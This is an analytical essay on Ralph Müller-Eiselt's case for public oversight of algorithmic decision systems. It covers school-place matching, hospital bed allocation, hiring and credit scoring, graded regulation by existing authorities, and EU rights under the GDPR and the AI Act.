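# Ralph Müller-Eiselt's case for public oversight of algorithmic decisions

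## Who Müller-Eiselt is and why he treats algorithms as a public matter

Ralph Müller-Eiselt, born in 1982, is a German specialist in education and digital policy. For years his main subject was software that helps decide who gets a job interview, which prisoners go free early or which school a child attends. He argues that such software is a public matter, that the public should have a say in its goals, and that neutral experts should check what it does. He developed this position at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation in Gütersloh that works on public policy. He often worked with Jörg Dräger, a former science minister of the city-state of Hamburg who sat on the foundation's board.

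Müller-Eiselt joined the foundation in 2010 as an assistant to its board, later became a senior expert, and from early 2019 directed its programmes on megatrends and on digitalisation and the common good (Forum Bildung Digitalisierung, 2023). Since 1 November 2023 he has run Forum Bildung Digitalisierung, an association of foundations concerned with digital change in schools. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, confirms that he still held the post in July 2026 and lists the Bertelsmann Stiftung among the Forum's paying members. His vocabulary has changed since the move. In the foreword to the Forum's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2026), he describes AI as part of the solution for schools and digital education as a way to increase participation, a word also central to his older argument.

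### The foundation and the texts

Reinhard Mohn, who built up the media company Bertelsmann, set up the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 1977. *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, a profile by the foundation's sister organisation in Washington, the Bertelsmann Foundation, attributes this to "social, corporate, and fiscal considerations". The Stiftung's *Imprint* describes it as an independent foundation under civil law, supervised by a district government, and lists Brigitte Mohn, the founder's daughter, on the executive board.

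The company also published the main statement of Müller-Eiselt's views, *Wir und die intelligenten Maschinen* ("We and the intelligent machines"), through an imprint of its German book group. In it, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt (2019) call their viewpoint independent and impartial, though by no means unpolitical. Even if that is so, a media company competes with Google and Facebook for advertising, and so has a stake in how the state treats those companies. This matters mostly for what Dräger and Müller-Eiselt write about monopolies. Their argument about school places and prison terms can be judged on its merits.

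From 2017 to 2022 the foundation ran a project called "Ethics of Algorithms", guided by what makes sense for society and not merely by what technology allows. Most of the texts come from this project, and some are better evidence of Müller-Eiselt's own views than others. He alone gave the talks *When Machines Judge People* (2017) and *Wir und die Algorithmen* (2020) ("We and the algorithms"), both of which survive as terse slides, and answered the questions in Education World's *The Global Search for Education*. He wrote the book with Dräger, and the foundation published an English edition, *We Humans and the Intelligent Machines* (2020), a year later. He also signed forewords to other people's studies. With the journalist Konrad Lischka, who led the project, he introduced the working paper by Krüger and Lischka (2018), *Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* ("So that machines serve people").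 With Dräger he introduced an opinion survey by Fischer and Petersen (2018), *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* ("What Germany knows and thinks about algorithms").

In the book, an algorithm is an unambiguous series of steps towards a given goal, such as a cake recipe. Müller-Eiselt is concerned more broadly with algorithmic decision-making (ADM), the whole process by which software makes or prepares a decision about people. As Krüger and Lischka describe it, people choose the goal and the data and find a way to measure what they are interested in (a social network may count comments to gauge how "relevant" a post is), and others then act on the output or overrule it. The process also includes complaints and corrections.

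Two other terms recur. Participation (*Teilhabe* in German) means a person's real access to education, work, health care, justice and public life. The common good means the interest of society as a whole, as opposed to the interest of whoever runs or buys the system.

### The argument

Müller-Eiselt nowhere writes his case out as a formal proof. Put together from the talks, the interview and the book, it runs roughly like this:

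1. Software repeats human decisions at scale, the bad ones along with the good.
2. The goal that a system pursues is a choice between values, and people make that choice.
3. Errors can enter through the goal, the data, the code and the way people use the output.
4. A system that people built with good intentions can therefore still do harm.
5. So where a system affects participation, society should settle its goals, and neutral parties should check its results.

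Müller-Eiselt is most blunt about scale. "Algorithms scale human decisions", he wrote on a slide in 2017, adding that people determine whether algorithms strengthen or weaken social equality. According to the foreword he signed with Dräger, software in Australia checks 20,000 welfare payments a week, which would take human staff a year. If such software got one case in a hundred wrong, it would misjudge 200 people every week.

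However, a correction to a program also reaches everyone the program assesses. Human errors affect many people too, but they are scattered, so nobody can correct them in one place. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt report, for example, that the strictest judge in New York City demands bail more than twice as often as the most lenient. Software should therefore be checked carefully because of its scale, but that scale is hardly a reason to prefer human decisions.

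Laws and official forms also work at scale, and a badly drafted tax rule hurts millions. But anyone can read a tax rule and challenge it in court, unlike a scoring formula inside a purchased program. Much of the worry about scale is really about secrecy, which existed before the software. James Vacca, the book's hero and the New York councillor behind the city's 2017 law on automated decisions, encountered it in the 1980s when he asked for more police in his part of the Bronx. The authorities told him that the crime rate was too low and would not show him the formula.

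In his 2020 lecture, Müller-Eiselt divides algorithmic decision-making into training data, input data, program code, goals, and interpretation and use. He identifies discriminatory goals, skewed training data and faulty implementation as three points where things go wrong. Faulty implementation is easy to overlook because the program itself may be sound. Krüger and Lischka cite Chicago's "Strategic Subject List", which calculated a person's risk of becoming involved in crime. The city developed it for prevention, but it ended up as a tool for investigating crimes, a fault that testing the code would not have revealed.

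In the 2017 talk, Müller-Eiselt distinguishes systems whose purpose is wrong from systems that have a decent purpose but bad results, and he describes two mechanisms that can cause such results. The first is a lack of alternatives. If every employer buys the same screening program, an applicant it rejects once has nowhere else to go. The second is one-sided feedback. An employer who rejects an applicant on the basis of a forecast never learns whether the forecast was right, because the applicant never gets the chance to prove it wrong. The book gives an example of this feedback problem from policing. Officers find the most crime where they look hardest, so patrols that follow the data produce more data of the same kind, and police record many minor drug offences in some districts while missing them in others.

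None of this is very controversial as a description, but it is harder to conclude from it that society should set the goals. People often make value choices without asking the public, and a newspaper editor or a landlord would not accept that a choice belongs to everyone simply because it involves values. Müller-Eiselt's further reason is participation. In the foreword with Lischka, he asks for a public debate that includes the people a system may affect, where that system influences their chances of taking part in society. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt draw the same line when they observe that hardly anyone minds anti-lock brakes acting on their own, while most people would mind a program deciding on early release from prison.

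That helps, but it does not settle where to draw the line, and one of their own examples is hard to place. Suppose an accident closes a motorway and traffic will only flow if some cars take a short diversion and others a long one. A programmer who cares about the environment would send the economical cars the long way, since that saves fuel overall. Luxury cars that burn more fuel would then arrive first, which seems unfair, so a programmer who cares about fairness would assign the routes by lot. They conclude that the choice calls for political judgement and that carmakers and programmers should not make it alone. They may be right, but a few extra minutes on the road scarcely affect anyone's participation, and if this case needs a public debate, a great many others do too.

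In the survey by Fischer and Petersen, 45 percent of Germans could not say what came to mind at the word "algorithm", and 46 percent were undecided whether algorithms bring more opportunities or more risks. The foreword cites these results as a reason to start the debate. They are equally a reason to doubt that a debate held at that time would have settled any goals. This is presumably why Müller-Eiselt and Dräger also call for control, competition and better knowledge of algorithms among citizens and officials.

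### A hospital bed and a school place

The clearest example of goals as value choices in the 2020 lecture is a hospital that wants software to allocate patients to beds. Müller-Eiselt lists four goals the software might have: the fullest use of the hospital, the highest possible billing to insurers, the best care for patients, or the hospital's reputation. In the slide's heading, he advises against leaving the choice to programmers and data scientists.

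In an invented example, a clinic has one free bed and three patients who could take it, and the goal set for its software determines who does. If the goal is the best care, the bed goes to an old man with pneumonia, who needs it most. If it is billing, the bed goes to a woman awaiting a routine hip operation, who would bring in the highest fee. If it is reputation, the bed goes to a patient with a rare disease, whose treatment would get the clinic into the medical journals. If it is full use of capacity, the bed goes to whoever fits the gap in the schedule, regardless of illness.

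The data are identical each time, and the code may be flawless. Better data would not settle the matter either, because the software's answer cannot be wrong until someone has chosen the goal. A real hospital would probably combine the goals and give each a weight. Those weights would then be the value choice, though outsiders would find it harder to see.

One could argue that the public does not need to choose the order of goals, because medical ethics and insurance law already set it for hospitals and the software only has to follow it. Müller-Eiselt's example still counts against this argument, since nobody can tell whether the software follows those rules without knowing what goal its makers gave it.

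His favourite success story is the allocation of high-school places in New York City. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt write that until 2003 officials did this by hand, and 41 percent of pupils got no place at any of the schools they had asked for. Some children held several offers while others had none. The city then adopted a procedure designed by the economist Alvin Roth, who later won a Nobel prize. In its standard form, every pupil first applies to the school at the top of their list. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to the next school on their lists, which may drop a pupil it was holding to take one it ranks higher. These rounds continue until no rejected pupil has a school left to try. The places then become final, with no pupil holding more than one.

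The authors report that 96 percent of pupils now get a school they asked for. Both figures are their own, and they are not quite comparable, because pupils used to name four schools and now name twelve out of more than 400, which makes it easier to get one on their list. The book acknowledges this but insists that the longer list does not account for the whole gain. Müller-Eiselt's 2020 slide gives both percentages without the caveat.

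The book's other figures allow a rough check. Half of the pupils get their first choice and another third get their second, so about 83 percent get one of their top two. Under the old system, only 59 percent got any of their four choices. If the figures are right, the improvement is large, even allowing for the possibility that parents filled in their lists differently under the old rules.

The procedure matches wishes to school places, but it does not create good schools. The authors openly acknowledge that children from poorer homes and with weaker marks still tend to end up in underfunded schools, while wealthier families get help with their lists, sometimes from paid advisers. The foreword with Lischka also uses school places to argue that anyone who asks for the best distribution of existing places has decided to leave the shortage alone before any code is written. The system is a success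 by the goal the city gave it, but its results are much more modest when measured by participation.

Müller-Eiselt contrasts New York with France. According to his 2017 slides, the French system uses secret criteria to distribute students partly by postcode, and so indirectly by social background. In 2020 he described France as failing with an opaque system for university places. He neither names the system nor gives any figures on the slides, so the comparison illustrates his argument but does little to test it. The French system, as he describes it, also had both worse criteria and less openness than New York's, so one cannot tell which caused the harm.

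The contrast depends on New York being open, but even that is uncertain. The 2017 slide praises a "transparent matching process", while the book lists schools among the areas where neither New Yorkers nor their councillors knew what data the city's algorithms used. Perhaps the principle of the matching was public but the details were not.

### Doctor and machine

The book gives a second, more hopeful reason for shaping these systems, which is that people and software work best together. It favours the term "augmented intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", meaning machines that extend human abilities and work only on human instructions. As an example, the Bertelsmann Stiftung writes in its summary of the book that computers are better at detecting tumours, but that the error rate drops to "an absolute minimum" only when doctor and algorithm work together. It cites no study for this.

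It cannot be right as a general rule, and some of the best counterexamples come from his own circle. The New York procedure replaced the officials who used to allocate school places rather than assisting them. Anti-lock brakes adjust the braking without the driver's approval. *Algorithmen fürs Gemeinwohl* ("Algorithms for the common good"), an article by interface, a think tank that worked with the foundation, points out that traffic flows far worse when the lights fail and police officers take over the junction.

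In medicine the claim is at least plausible, because a doctor may notice things that the software misses. But the summary leaves out a condition. A doctor who sometimes overrules the software improves on its results only if, in those cases, the doctor is right more often than the software would have been. The doctor therefore has to know when the software is wrong, which takes more than being a good doctor.

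A made-up example shows how demanding this can be. Suppose that on a set of hard cases the machine is right 80 percent of the time and the doctor, working alone, 40 percent. If the doctor overrules the machine in 20 of 100 such cases, picked more or less blindly, the doctor gets about 8 of those 20 right, while the machine would have got about 16. Together they get roughly 72 of the 100 cases right, compared with 80 for the machine alone.

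If the doctor instead intervenes in only 10 cases, of which the machine gets 2 right and the doctor gets 7 right, the pair reaches 85. The result depends on which cases the doctor chooses, and a doctor who is weaker overall may still choose well.

There are other reasons to keep the doctor. In *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, a case study of medical image scanning, Pieper and Gleasure (2025) observe that handing a task over completely to AI is often impossible or undesirable for technical, ethical or legal reasons. These reasons can hold even if the doctor and the AI together don't make the fewest mistakes. A patient may reasonably want a person to be responsible for the diagnosis, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

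The case for oversight does not need the hopeful premise. Even if the machine alone were the best diagnostician in every field, someone would still have to decide whether the hospital's software should favour the sickest patient or the best-paying one. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt partly obscure this by basing their argument for human control on what machines cannot do. In 2019 they wrote that AI was confined to narrow tasks and could not transfer insights or weigh competing interests. General-purpose models have since made that description obsolete. But the right to set the goals does not depend on ability. A city council decides how to distribute school places because the residents elected it, and it would keep that right even if a program could draft a better plan.

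If the premise fails, so do some of the book's reassurances. The foundation promises in its summary that human professionals will make the final decision on job applicants, as though that were a safeguard in itself. Krüger and Lischka ask whether an office has enough staff, whether they are trained to interpret a forecast, and whether their position leaves them free to overrule it. Where the answer is no, the official at the end of the process does little more than sign. Outside checks would then be more important than the picture of doctor and machine side by side suggests.

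## Graded control by existing authorities

In his 2020 lecture, Müller-Eiselt named four factors that should decide how much outside control a system needs: its reach, the structure of its market, its relevance to participation and its potential for harm. This control can take place before the system goes into use, while it is running, or afterwards.

Reach presumably means how many people the system assesses, and market structure whether someone it treats badly can go elsewhere. None of the four factors concerns the technology. Two years earlier, in the paper for which Müller-Eiselt shared responsibility, Krüger and Lischka suggested sorting systems partly by their type and complexity. Müller-Eiselt's list drops complexity and adds market structure. That seems an improvement, since complexity mostly affects how hard a system is to test, and a simple table of points can keep someone out of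 a job just as effectively as a program that learns from millions of examples.

Müller-Eiselt does not explain how to combine the four factors, though the method can change how strictly a program is checked. If a single prison used a program to recommend early release for 50 inmates, the program would affect few people, but an error could keep someone in prison for years longer. A regulator who averaged the factors would give it moderate attention, while one who went by the highest factor would check it strictly. In the interview with Education World, Müller-Eiselt says that a risk assessment before use becomes more important the more a system can affect participation, so he would probably want the strict check. But that rule would also require strict checks of nearly every program for hiring, credit or school places, so the level of control would vary less than the four factors suggest.

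### Medicines, food and plane crashes

The lecture includes seven comparisons to show that the state already exercises control at different times. Drug approval, vehicle registration and building permits come before use. Food inspection continues as long as a restaurant is open, and Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation starts work after something has gone wrong. Company auditors and courts of audit, which examine how public bodies spend money, are harder to classify because they review finished accounts but return regularly.

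Drug approval is the most demanding of these models, but it fits software imperfectly. Unlike a pill, a program changes after approval with every update, and some programs keep learning from new data. Martini (2019), in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* ("Outlines of a control system for algorithm-based decision processes"), therefore considers a single certificate before use only partly suitable and prefers audits throughout a system's life. Martini, a law professor in Speyer who sat on the German government's Data Ethics Commission, wrote the report for the federation of German consumer organisations.

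Another weakness of the air-accident comparison is that wrongful decisions by software are harder to notice than plane crashes. An applicant whom a program wrongly rejects usually just gets a polite letter, so control after the fact depends on someone collecting such cases and making them public. In the Australian welfare case, according to Krüger and Lischka, a first count found that the software had been wrong at least 20,000 times, and people spent months getting the errors corrected. The public debate began when organisations of those affected compiled individual cases and took them to the media.

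Oversight also depends on records. Investigators can reconstruct a flight because the aircraft carries a recorder, but most software has nothing comparable unless its operator builds it in. Martini would require operators to log what a program does where its actions could cause lasting damage. In less sensitive areas he would leave the choice to them, but an operator without adequate logs would have to prove in court that the program had acted lawfully.

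### Existing authorities or a new one

According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary of the book, Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want the legislature to add to existing laws and strengthen established bodies such as financial supervisors and drug regulators. They reject both a separate algorithm law and a standard technical inspection for every algorithm.

The best reason to leave oversight to existing authorities is that nobody can judge a program without understanding the field it is used in. Krüger and Lischka point out that an examiner has to know how drugs work to test software for pharmacology. A drug regulator would only have to learn the statistics, which is hard enough, while a general inspector of algorithms who already knew the statistics would have to learn medicine, lending and police work.

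Writing laws about algorithms as such also creates a problem. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act prohibits discrimination only in certain areas, such as work, education and everyday mass transactions. Martini considers extending it to all unequal treatment that results from an algorithmic evaluation. In areas the act does not cover now, people could then sue over unfair treatment by a program but not over the same treatment by a clerk, which is hard to defend if the harm is the same. Martini is wary of going so far, because people have abused the act to collect compensation. He suggests adding particular areas instead, such as consumer contracts based on a score, which is close to what Dräger and Müller-Eiselt have in mind.

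The best-known alternative came from a talk at the foundation itself. In *Virtuelle öffentliche Räume* ("Virtual public spaces"), the computer scientist Katharina Zweig (2016) proposed an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect cars in Germany. It would be an independent, non-profit body that awarded a seal and preferably also did research. It would look for the smallest set of algorithms that needed testing. Zweig argued that most algorithms are harmless, that product liability gives insurers, for example, a reason to care whether the rest are correct, and that competitors can offer more neutral ones.

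Zweig, like Dräger and Müller-Eiselt, wanted graded control. She did not propose inspecting every single algorithm, which they reject. They disagree over who should exercise control and with what powers. A seal works when the person at risk also chooses the product, as with a child's car seat. Job applicants do not choose the employer's software, and a missing seal does not help them if the employer doesn't mind. An authority that can demand changes is more useful to them, and on this point Müller-Eiselt's approach seems stronger.

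A single state authority for algorithms would have such powers, and Martini sees its appeal because it could quickly bring technical experts together. But he expects the existing specialised authorities to keep these tasks for the foreseeable future, for three reasons. The work ranges from competition to data protection to discrimination and needs specialists in each. The German constitution leaves most enforcement of federal law to the states. EU law guarantees independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply transfer their duties to a new body. He proposes a federal unit to support the specialised authorities with technical knowledge, much as the Federal Office for Information Security does in its field.

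Martini's position is therefore fairly close to Müller-Eiselt's, though he is much more specific about the powers authorities should have. He wants them to see a system's source code, how it learns, the data behind it and its results. He also wants operators to keep a technical connection open so that officials can test the version in use. The consumer federation that commissioned him, vzbv (2019), also asked for a system of several elements rather than a single institution, including duties for operators, certification and supervisory authorities.

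### Tested purposes and published code

Müller-Eiselt told Education World that publishing the code would not help most of the people affected to understand how a decision came about. He wants each system to have a plain statement of purpose that neutral experts with access to the relevant information and data can test. In the 2020 lecture he compares this to the package leaflet in a box of medicine. Zweig had made the same comparison four years earlier, describing a more detailed leaflet that would state the problem the algorithm "cures", where it is meant to be used, its assumptions and its side effects.

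The evidence mostly supports his doubts about published code. Anyone could read the source code of OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, yet a serious security hole called Heartbleed stayed in it for years. Krüger and Lischka report that maintaining the program was essentially one full-time employee's job. Openness can also do damage. Zweig said that website owners promptly began to manipulate Google's original method for ranking web pages when it became public.

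However, these cases show only that publication is not enough, not that review by a closed circle of experts would be. Krüger and Lischka also observe that the debate about COMPAS, a program that assesses offenders' risk of reoffending in the United States, only began after the newsroom ProPublica had gathered and analysed the data at great effort. Official experts might have found the same problems, but nobody had sent any to examine the program. If outsiders get no access, the public has to trust the authority to check for the right problems.

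Under Martini's sensible compromise, consumer associations and similar groups could require an authority to test a system if they presented signs of unlawful practice and could not otherwise do their job. They would not have access to the system themselves, because tests can expose trade secrets and even make a system less stable. This would fit Müller-Eiselt's scheme well, although he does not propose it.

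A statement of purpose also has to be precise enough for an expert to check whether the algorithm achieves it. "Predicts which applicants will still work here in two years" can be checked, but "finds the best applicants" can't, because any ranking fits it.

### A hiring program as an illustration

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications for most of a country's large retailers. The program handles two million applications a year and rejects 1.8 million of them. Suppose also that a family bakery has written its own small program, which sorts 300 applications a year.

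Both programs affect access to work, so they are equally relevant to participation, but they differ on the other factors. The retail program screens far more applicants, and those it rejects may go months without a job because they have few other large shops to try. Someone the bakery turns down can apply across the street. Under Müller-Eiselt's factors, the bakery's program might need no oversight beyond ordinary employment law, while the retail program would need checks at all three stages.

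Suppose the seller of a hiring program declares, before it is used, that it predicts which applicants will stay for two years. Experts test it on old applications and find that it does this quite well, but that it ranks people with career gaps lower, many of them mothers who stayed at home with young children. The program may be unacceptable even though the seller's statement is true. Müller-Eiselt wants society to decide questions such as whether it is fair to select people for staying two years, which testing the statement cannot answer.

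While the program is in use, an authority compares rejections across groups every few months. It could also ask retailers to interview a random one in a thousand of the people the program rejects, or 1,800 people a year across the industry. Some of them would get jobs and do well, giving employers feedback they otherwise lack.

Afterwards, if many complaints come in, investigators use the logs to find out what went wrong, and every retailer gets the correction. The comparison with air accidents is most useful here, because investigating a crash helps people who were not on the plane.

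### When everyone buys the same program

The most distinctive part of Müller-Eiselt's scheme is its inclusion of market structure. This is meant to address the danger that software shuts people out of the labour market altogether, which he and Dräger also raise. Simple arithmetic shows why market structure needs separate treatment.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 suitable applicants each apply to the same three employers, and each employer's program wrongly rejects one in ten of them. If the employers use different programs whose errors are unrelated, the chance of three wrong rejections is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so about 10 people are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same program with the same settings, and it judges each application the same way every time, 1,000 people are rejected by all three. Each employer wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants in both situations,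 so an inspector who visited only one employer could not tell them apart.

Somebody therefore has to look at the whole market. Martini notes that the Federal Cartel Office can already investigate entire sectors in consumer matters. A similar power over hiring software would let an authority count how often every system rejects the same applicants. It would also be a good example of extending an existing body's role.

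Müller-Eiselt wants to prevent such dominance as well as supervise it. The lecture calls for an end to monopolies, including those on data, for suitable criteria when the state buys software, and for public support of projects that serve the common good. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary adds that only firms with access to good data can become serious competitors. Krüger and Lischka also argue that differences between competing systems reveal errors. If two programs disagree about the same applicant, for example, at least one of them needs checking.

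Shared data makes it easier for new firms to compete, but it may not produce the variety he hopes for. Krüger and Lischka's example is ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs that began in 2009 with 3.2 million pictures. In the annual contest based on it, the best program's recognition rate rose from 71.8 percent in 2010 to 97.3 percent in 2017. But Krüger and Lischka also mention that image recognition does considerably worse for some skin colours. If many firms train on one shared collection, they may all inherit its faults, and ten suppliers would then make the same mistakes as one.

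Having more than one system is not always better. The New York school procedure works because all the schools take part in the same matching, and rival matching programs would probably bring back the multiple offers of the old system. Where there are good reasons for a single system, the sensible conclusion from Müller-Eiselt's market factor is to control it more strictly rather than break it up.

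### Experts, gaps and general-purpose models

All this depends on whether the existing authorities can do the job, which is far from certain. Krüger and Lischka acknowledge that companies often hire experts in new fields sooner than the state and offer better pay and careers. Learning to audit a ranking program also takes years, much longer than a food inspector needs to learn to read a thermometer. Financial supervisors are probably the best prepared because they already oversee algorithmic trading, while other authorities start with much less experience.

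A new inspection body would have just as much difficulty, because it would have to recruit from the same small pool. The shortage is therefore a reason to share experts, as both Martini's support unit and the competence agency that Müller-Eiselt proposes would do. Sharing would not increase the number of experts, but it would spare a dozen authorities from each having to find their own. Martini considers a state-owned private company as a way to make hiring more flexible, but he warns that it would handle other firms' trade secrets and need strict legal safeguards.

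A more serious problem for Müller-Eiselt is that hiring, one of his main examples, falls into a gap between authorities. Drug regulators oversee medicines and financial supervisors oversee banks, but hiring has no obvious equivalent. Martini observes that data protection authorities lack expertise in discrimination law, while the federal anti-discrimination office lacks deeper expertise in data protection. A hiring program that uses personal data to disadvantage a group concerns both, and each can reasonably think the other is better placed to act.

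Krüger and Lischka suggest a way to find such gaps. The state would list the sectors that use algorithmic systems, decide which of them need supervision, and compare this with what existing authorities do and when they do it. This is sound advice, but filling a gap also requires an authority with the legal power to stop a program. A support unit can only tell that authority how the program works. For hiring, the legislature would have to name such an authority. This would still be cheaper and quicker than a general inspectorate, but it goes well beyond "strengthening" bodies that already do the work.

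General-purpose models pose a difficulty that Müller-Eiselt could hardly have planned for in early 2020. The maker of a hiring program or a school-matching procedure can declare its purpose, but a model that can both translate letters and rank job applicants has no single purpose, and a leaflet listing everything it might do would be worthless.

His own approach provides a decent first reply. He is concerned with the whole decision process, not only the program, and an employer who uses a general model to rank applicants has a purpose. The employer, or the firm that sold the finished service, can declare that purpose, and experts can test the model in that role. The same model might then face strict checks in hiring and none when it writes birthday greetings.

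This works less well when nobody sets up a system. If a personnel officer pastes 40 applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, there may be no purchase, statement or log, although the effect on the applicants is the same. An authority could still hold the employer responsible if it found out about the chatbot's use.

To apply Müller-Eiselt's factors properly, a regulator would have to measure reach and market structure for each product and for any model that several products share. Suppose ten firms each sell a hiring program with a tenth of the market, and all ten programs are built on the same model. Each program has modest reach and plenty of competitors, but if the model undervalues a certain kind of applicant, all ten may reject the same people, as in the example with three employers and one program. A supervisor responsible only for hiring would also see just part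 of the model's use.

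## Explanation, complaint and the knowledge to use them

An authority that checks a lending program once a year does little for someone whose bank has just refused them a loan. Dräger and Müller-Eiselt set four conditions to help such people. An algorithmic decision must always be recognisable as one, and in case of doubt "users or independent third parties" must be able to verify, understand and contest it. The user of a lending program is strictly the bank, but by "users" Dräger and Müller-Eiselt evidently mean the people the program assesses.

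A narrower demand is for programs to be transparent or easier to explain. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter in a volume that Kevin Werbach edited, calls this the standard response to "black box" algorithms and considers it too limited, especially in professions such as medicine and law. It recommends designing systems so that affected people can challenge them.

### A rejected loan applicant

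HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes how lending typically works. A credit bureau first calculates a score from the applicant's income, debts and past repayments. The bank feeds this score into its own "traffic light" model, which immediately approves or rejects the clear cases, and analysts look at the unclear ones.

Suppose a nurse asks her bank for 8,000 euros to buy a used car. The credit bureau has mistakenly filed another woman's unpaid phone bills under the nurse's name, so the light turns red and the bank rejects her within a minute. All four conditions must be met for her to get the error corrected.

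If a rejected applicant cannot tell that the decision was algorithmic, she will probably think someone at the bank found her salary too low. She then has no reason to ask about her data, and may try two more banks that get the same score from the same credit bureau.

If she knows about the score but nobody can check it, she has to take the bureau's word that it is correct. The bureau may believe this, since its program processed the data it had correctly.

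Experts could verify the formula behind a person's score and still miss an entry wrongly showing that she had unpaid phone bills. Only she knows that she has always paid them, so she has to be able to spot the error. She might not be able to if she gets a printout of 200 weighted variables that she cannot understand.

If the applicant understands the decision but cannot contest it, she still does not get the car. The bank may refer her to the credit bureau, which may correct the entry weeks later without anyone reopening her application.

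Her case is easy because everyone would agree that the phone bills are a mistake. Suppose her data are correct, but she has moved house three times in two years because her training took her to different hospitals. Of the people who move that often, 8 percent fail to repay, and the bank accepts at most 5 percent. The forecast is accurate, yet 92 of every 100 people whom the bank rejects for this reason would have repaid. The nurse can explain her moves, but the four conditions do not settle what counts as a good enough reason to change the decision. If the bank changed its decision whenever an applicant gave a persuasive explanation, it would again be relying on its clerks' personal impressions.

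### What European law gives her

In the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust*, a response to the European Commission's 2020 plans for AI rules, Müller-Eiselt and his colleague Carla Hustedt called for common EU rights to human intervention, to an explanation and to challenge a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already provided much of this, and judges and lawmakers have since added to it.

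Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply where a contract requires such a decision, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person get a human to intervene, state their view and contest the decision.

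The main limit is the word "solely" in Article 22. If an analyst looked at the nurse's file and confirmed the rejection, the bank could argue that the article no longer applied. A token glance should not count, but the nurse would find it hard to prove that the analyst did nothing more. *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), points out that regulators increasingly rely on a "human in the loop", although little is known empirically about how this works in practice.

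Credit bureaus could also avoid responsibility by saying that they only calculated scores and made no decisions, while the banks that did decide could not explain the scores. The EU Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau (C-634/21). It ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The nurse can therefore assert her rights against the bureau as well, though she may have to show how heavily the bank relied on the score. Even if a person at the bureau corrects the score, the bureau cannot grant her the loan.

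To get the explanation, she needs Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court explained this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the woman could demand an intelligible account of how the agency had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

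This fits Müller-Eiselt's view that published code helps few of the people affected. It would also help the nurse a great deal, because she would find the mistake at once if the bureau told her that she would have passed without the unpaid phone bills. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. That is fairer than a flat refusal, but it takes time. The ruling on the phone contract came about three years after the Austrian court asked for it.

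The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right as well. It covers credit checks that involve automated processing, even if they are not fully automated. The lender has to tell rejected applicants that it used such processing and how they can contest the decision, and they can demand an explanation and a review by a person. For loans, this comes closest to what Dräger and Müller-Eiselt want, and it follows their preference for adding to the law of individual sectors.

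The AI Act extends the right to an explanation to other areas, such as hiring and education. Under Article 86, people can ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system what role the system played in a decision that seriously affects them and what the main elements of that decision were. This right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if a human made the final decision. However, it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it does not entitle people to have the decision changed. It also does not cover decisions based on a simple table of points if the table does not count as AI.

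Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the responsible authority about a suspected breach of the act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the act does not oblige it to decide the complainant's case. The GDPR is stronger here, because people can go to court if a data protection authority fails to deal with their complaint.

Verification remains the weakest of the four conditions for the applicant herself. She can check her own data, but she depends on an authority with access to the system to check whether the formula is fair to nurses or to people who move often.

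### Who would think of asking

Müller-Eiselt argues that such rights are of little use without knowledge. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, he and Dräger want every citizen to be able to assess whether and how an algorithm's decisions matter to them. His best evidence that many cannot comes from surveys carried out for the foundation by the Allensbach institute, a German polling organisation.

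For the survey by Fischer and Petersen, interviewers spoke face to face with 1,221 people aged 16 and over in January 2018. While 72 percent had heard the word "algorithm", only 10 percent said they knew fairly well how algorithms work. Forty-eight percent knew that algorithms rate people's creditworthiness, and 35 percent knew that they help to preselect job applicants. So about half of Germans would have had no particular reason to ask about a score after a bank rejected them.

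People had much firmer views on control. In the same survey, 63 percent wanted stricter checks, only 7 percent thought them unnecessary, and 73 percent supported banning decisions that algorithms make alone.

The preference for human decisions deserves more caution. Asked to choose between two statements, 79 percent of respondents preferred people to make decisions about them and 6 percent preferred algorithms. But the statement in favour of people conceded that algorithms might be objective but expressed unease about them, while the other praised algorithms "instead of" people. Neither statement offered the option of a person assisted by a program.

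Fischer and Petersen call most of the answers spontaneous reactions, and they tested how easily these shift. Half of the respondents read a list of 16 uses of algorithms before saying how strongly algorithms would affect their lives in ten years. In this group, 61 percent expected a strong effect, compared with 48 percent of those who answered before seeing the list.

The foundation repeated some of the questions in January 2022 with 1,090 people. Overdiek and Petersen (2022) report the results in *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz weiß und denkt* ("What Germany knows and thinks about algorithms and artificial intelligence"), with a foreword signed by Müller-Eiselt and Julia Gundlach. By then, 81 percent had heard of algorithms, and the share who said they knew at least roughly how algorithms work had risen from 41 to 60 percent. Only about half the sample, 523 people,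 got these questions, so the margin of error is probably over four points rather than the three given for the whole survey, but the increase is still far too large to be chance.

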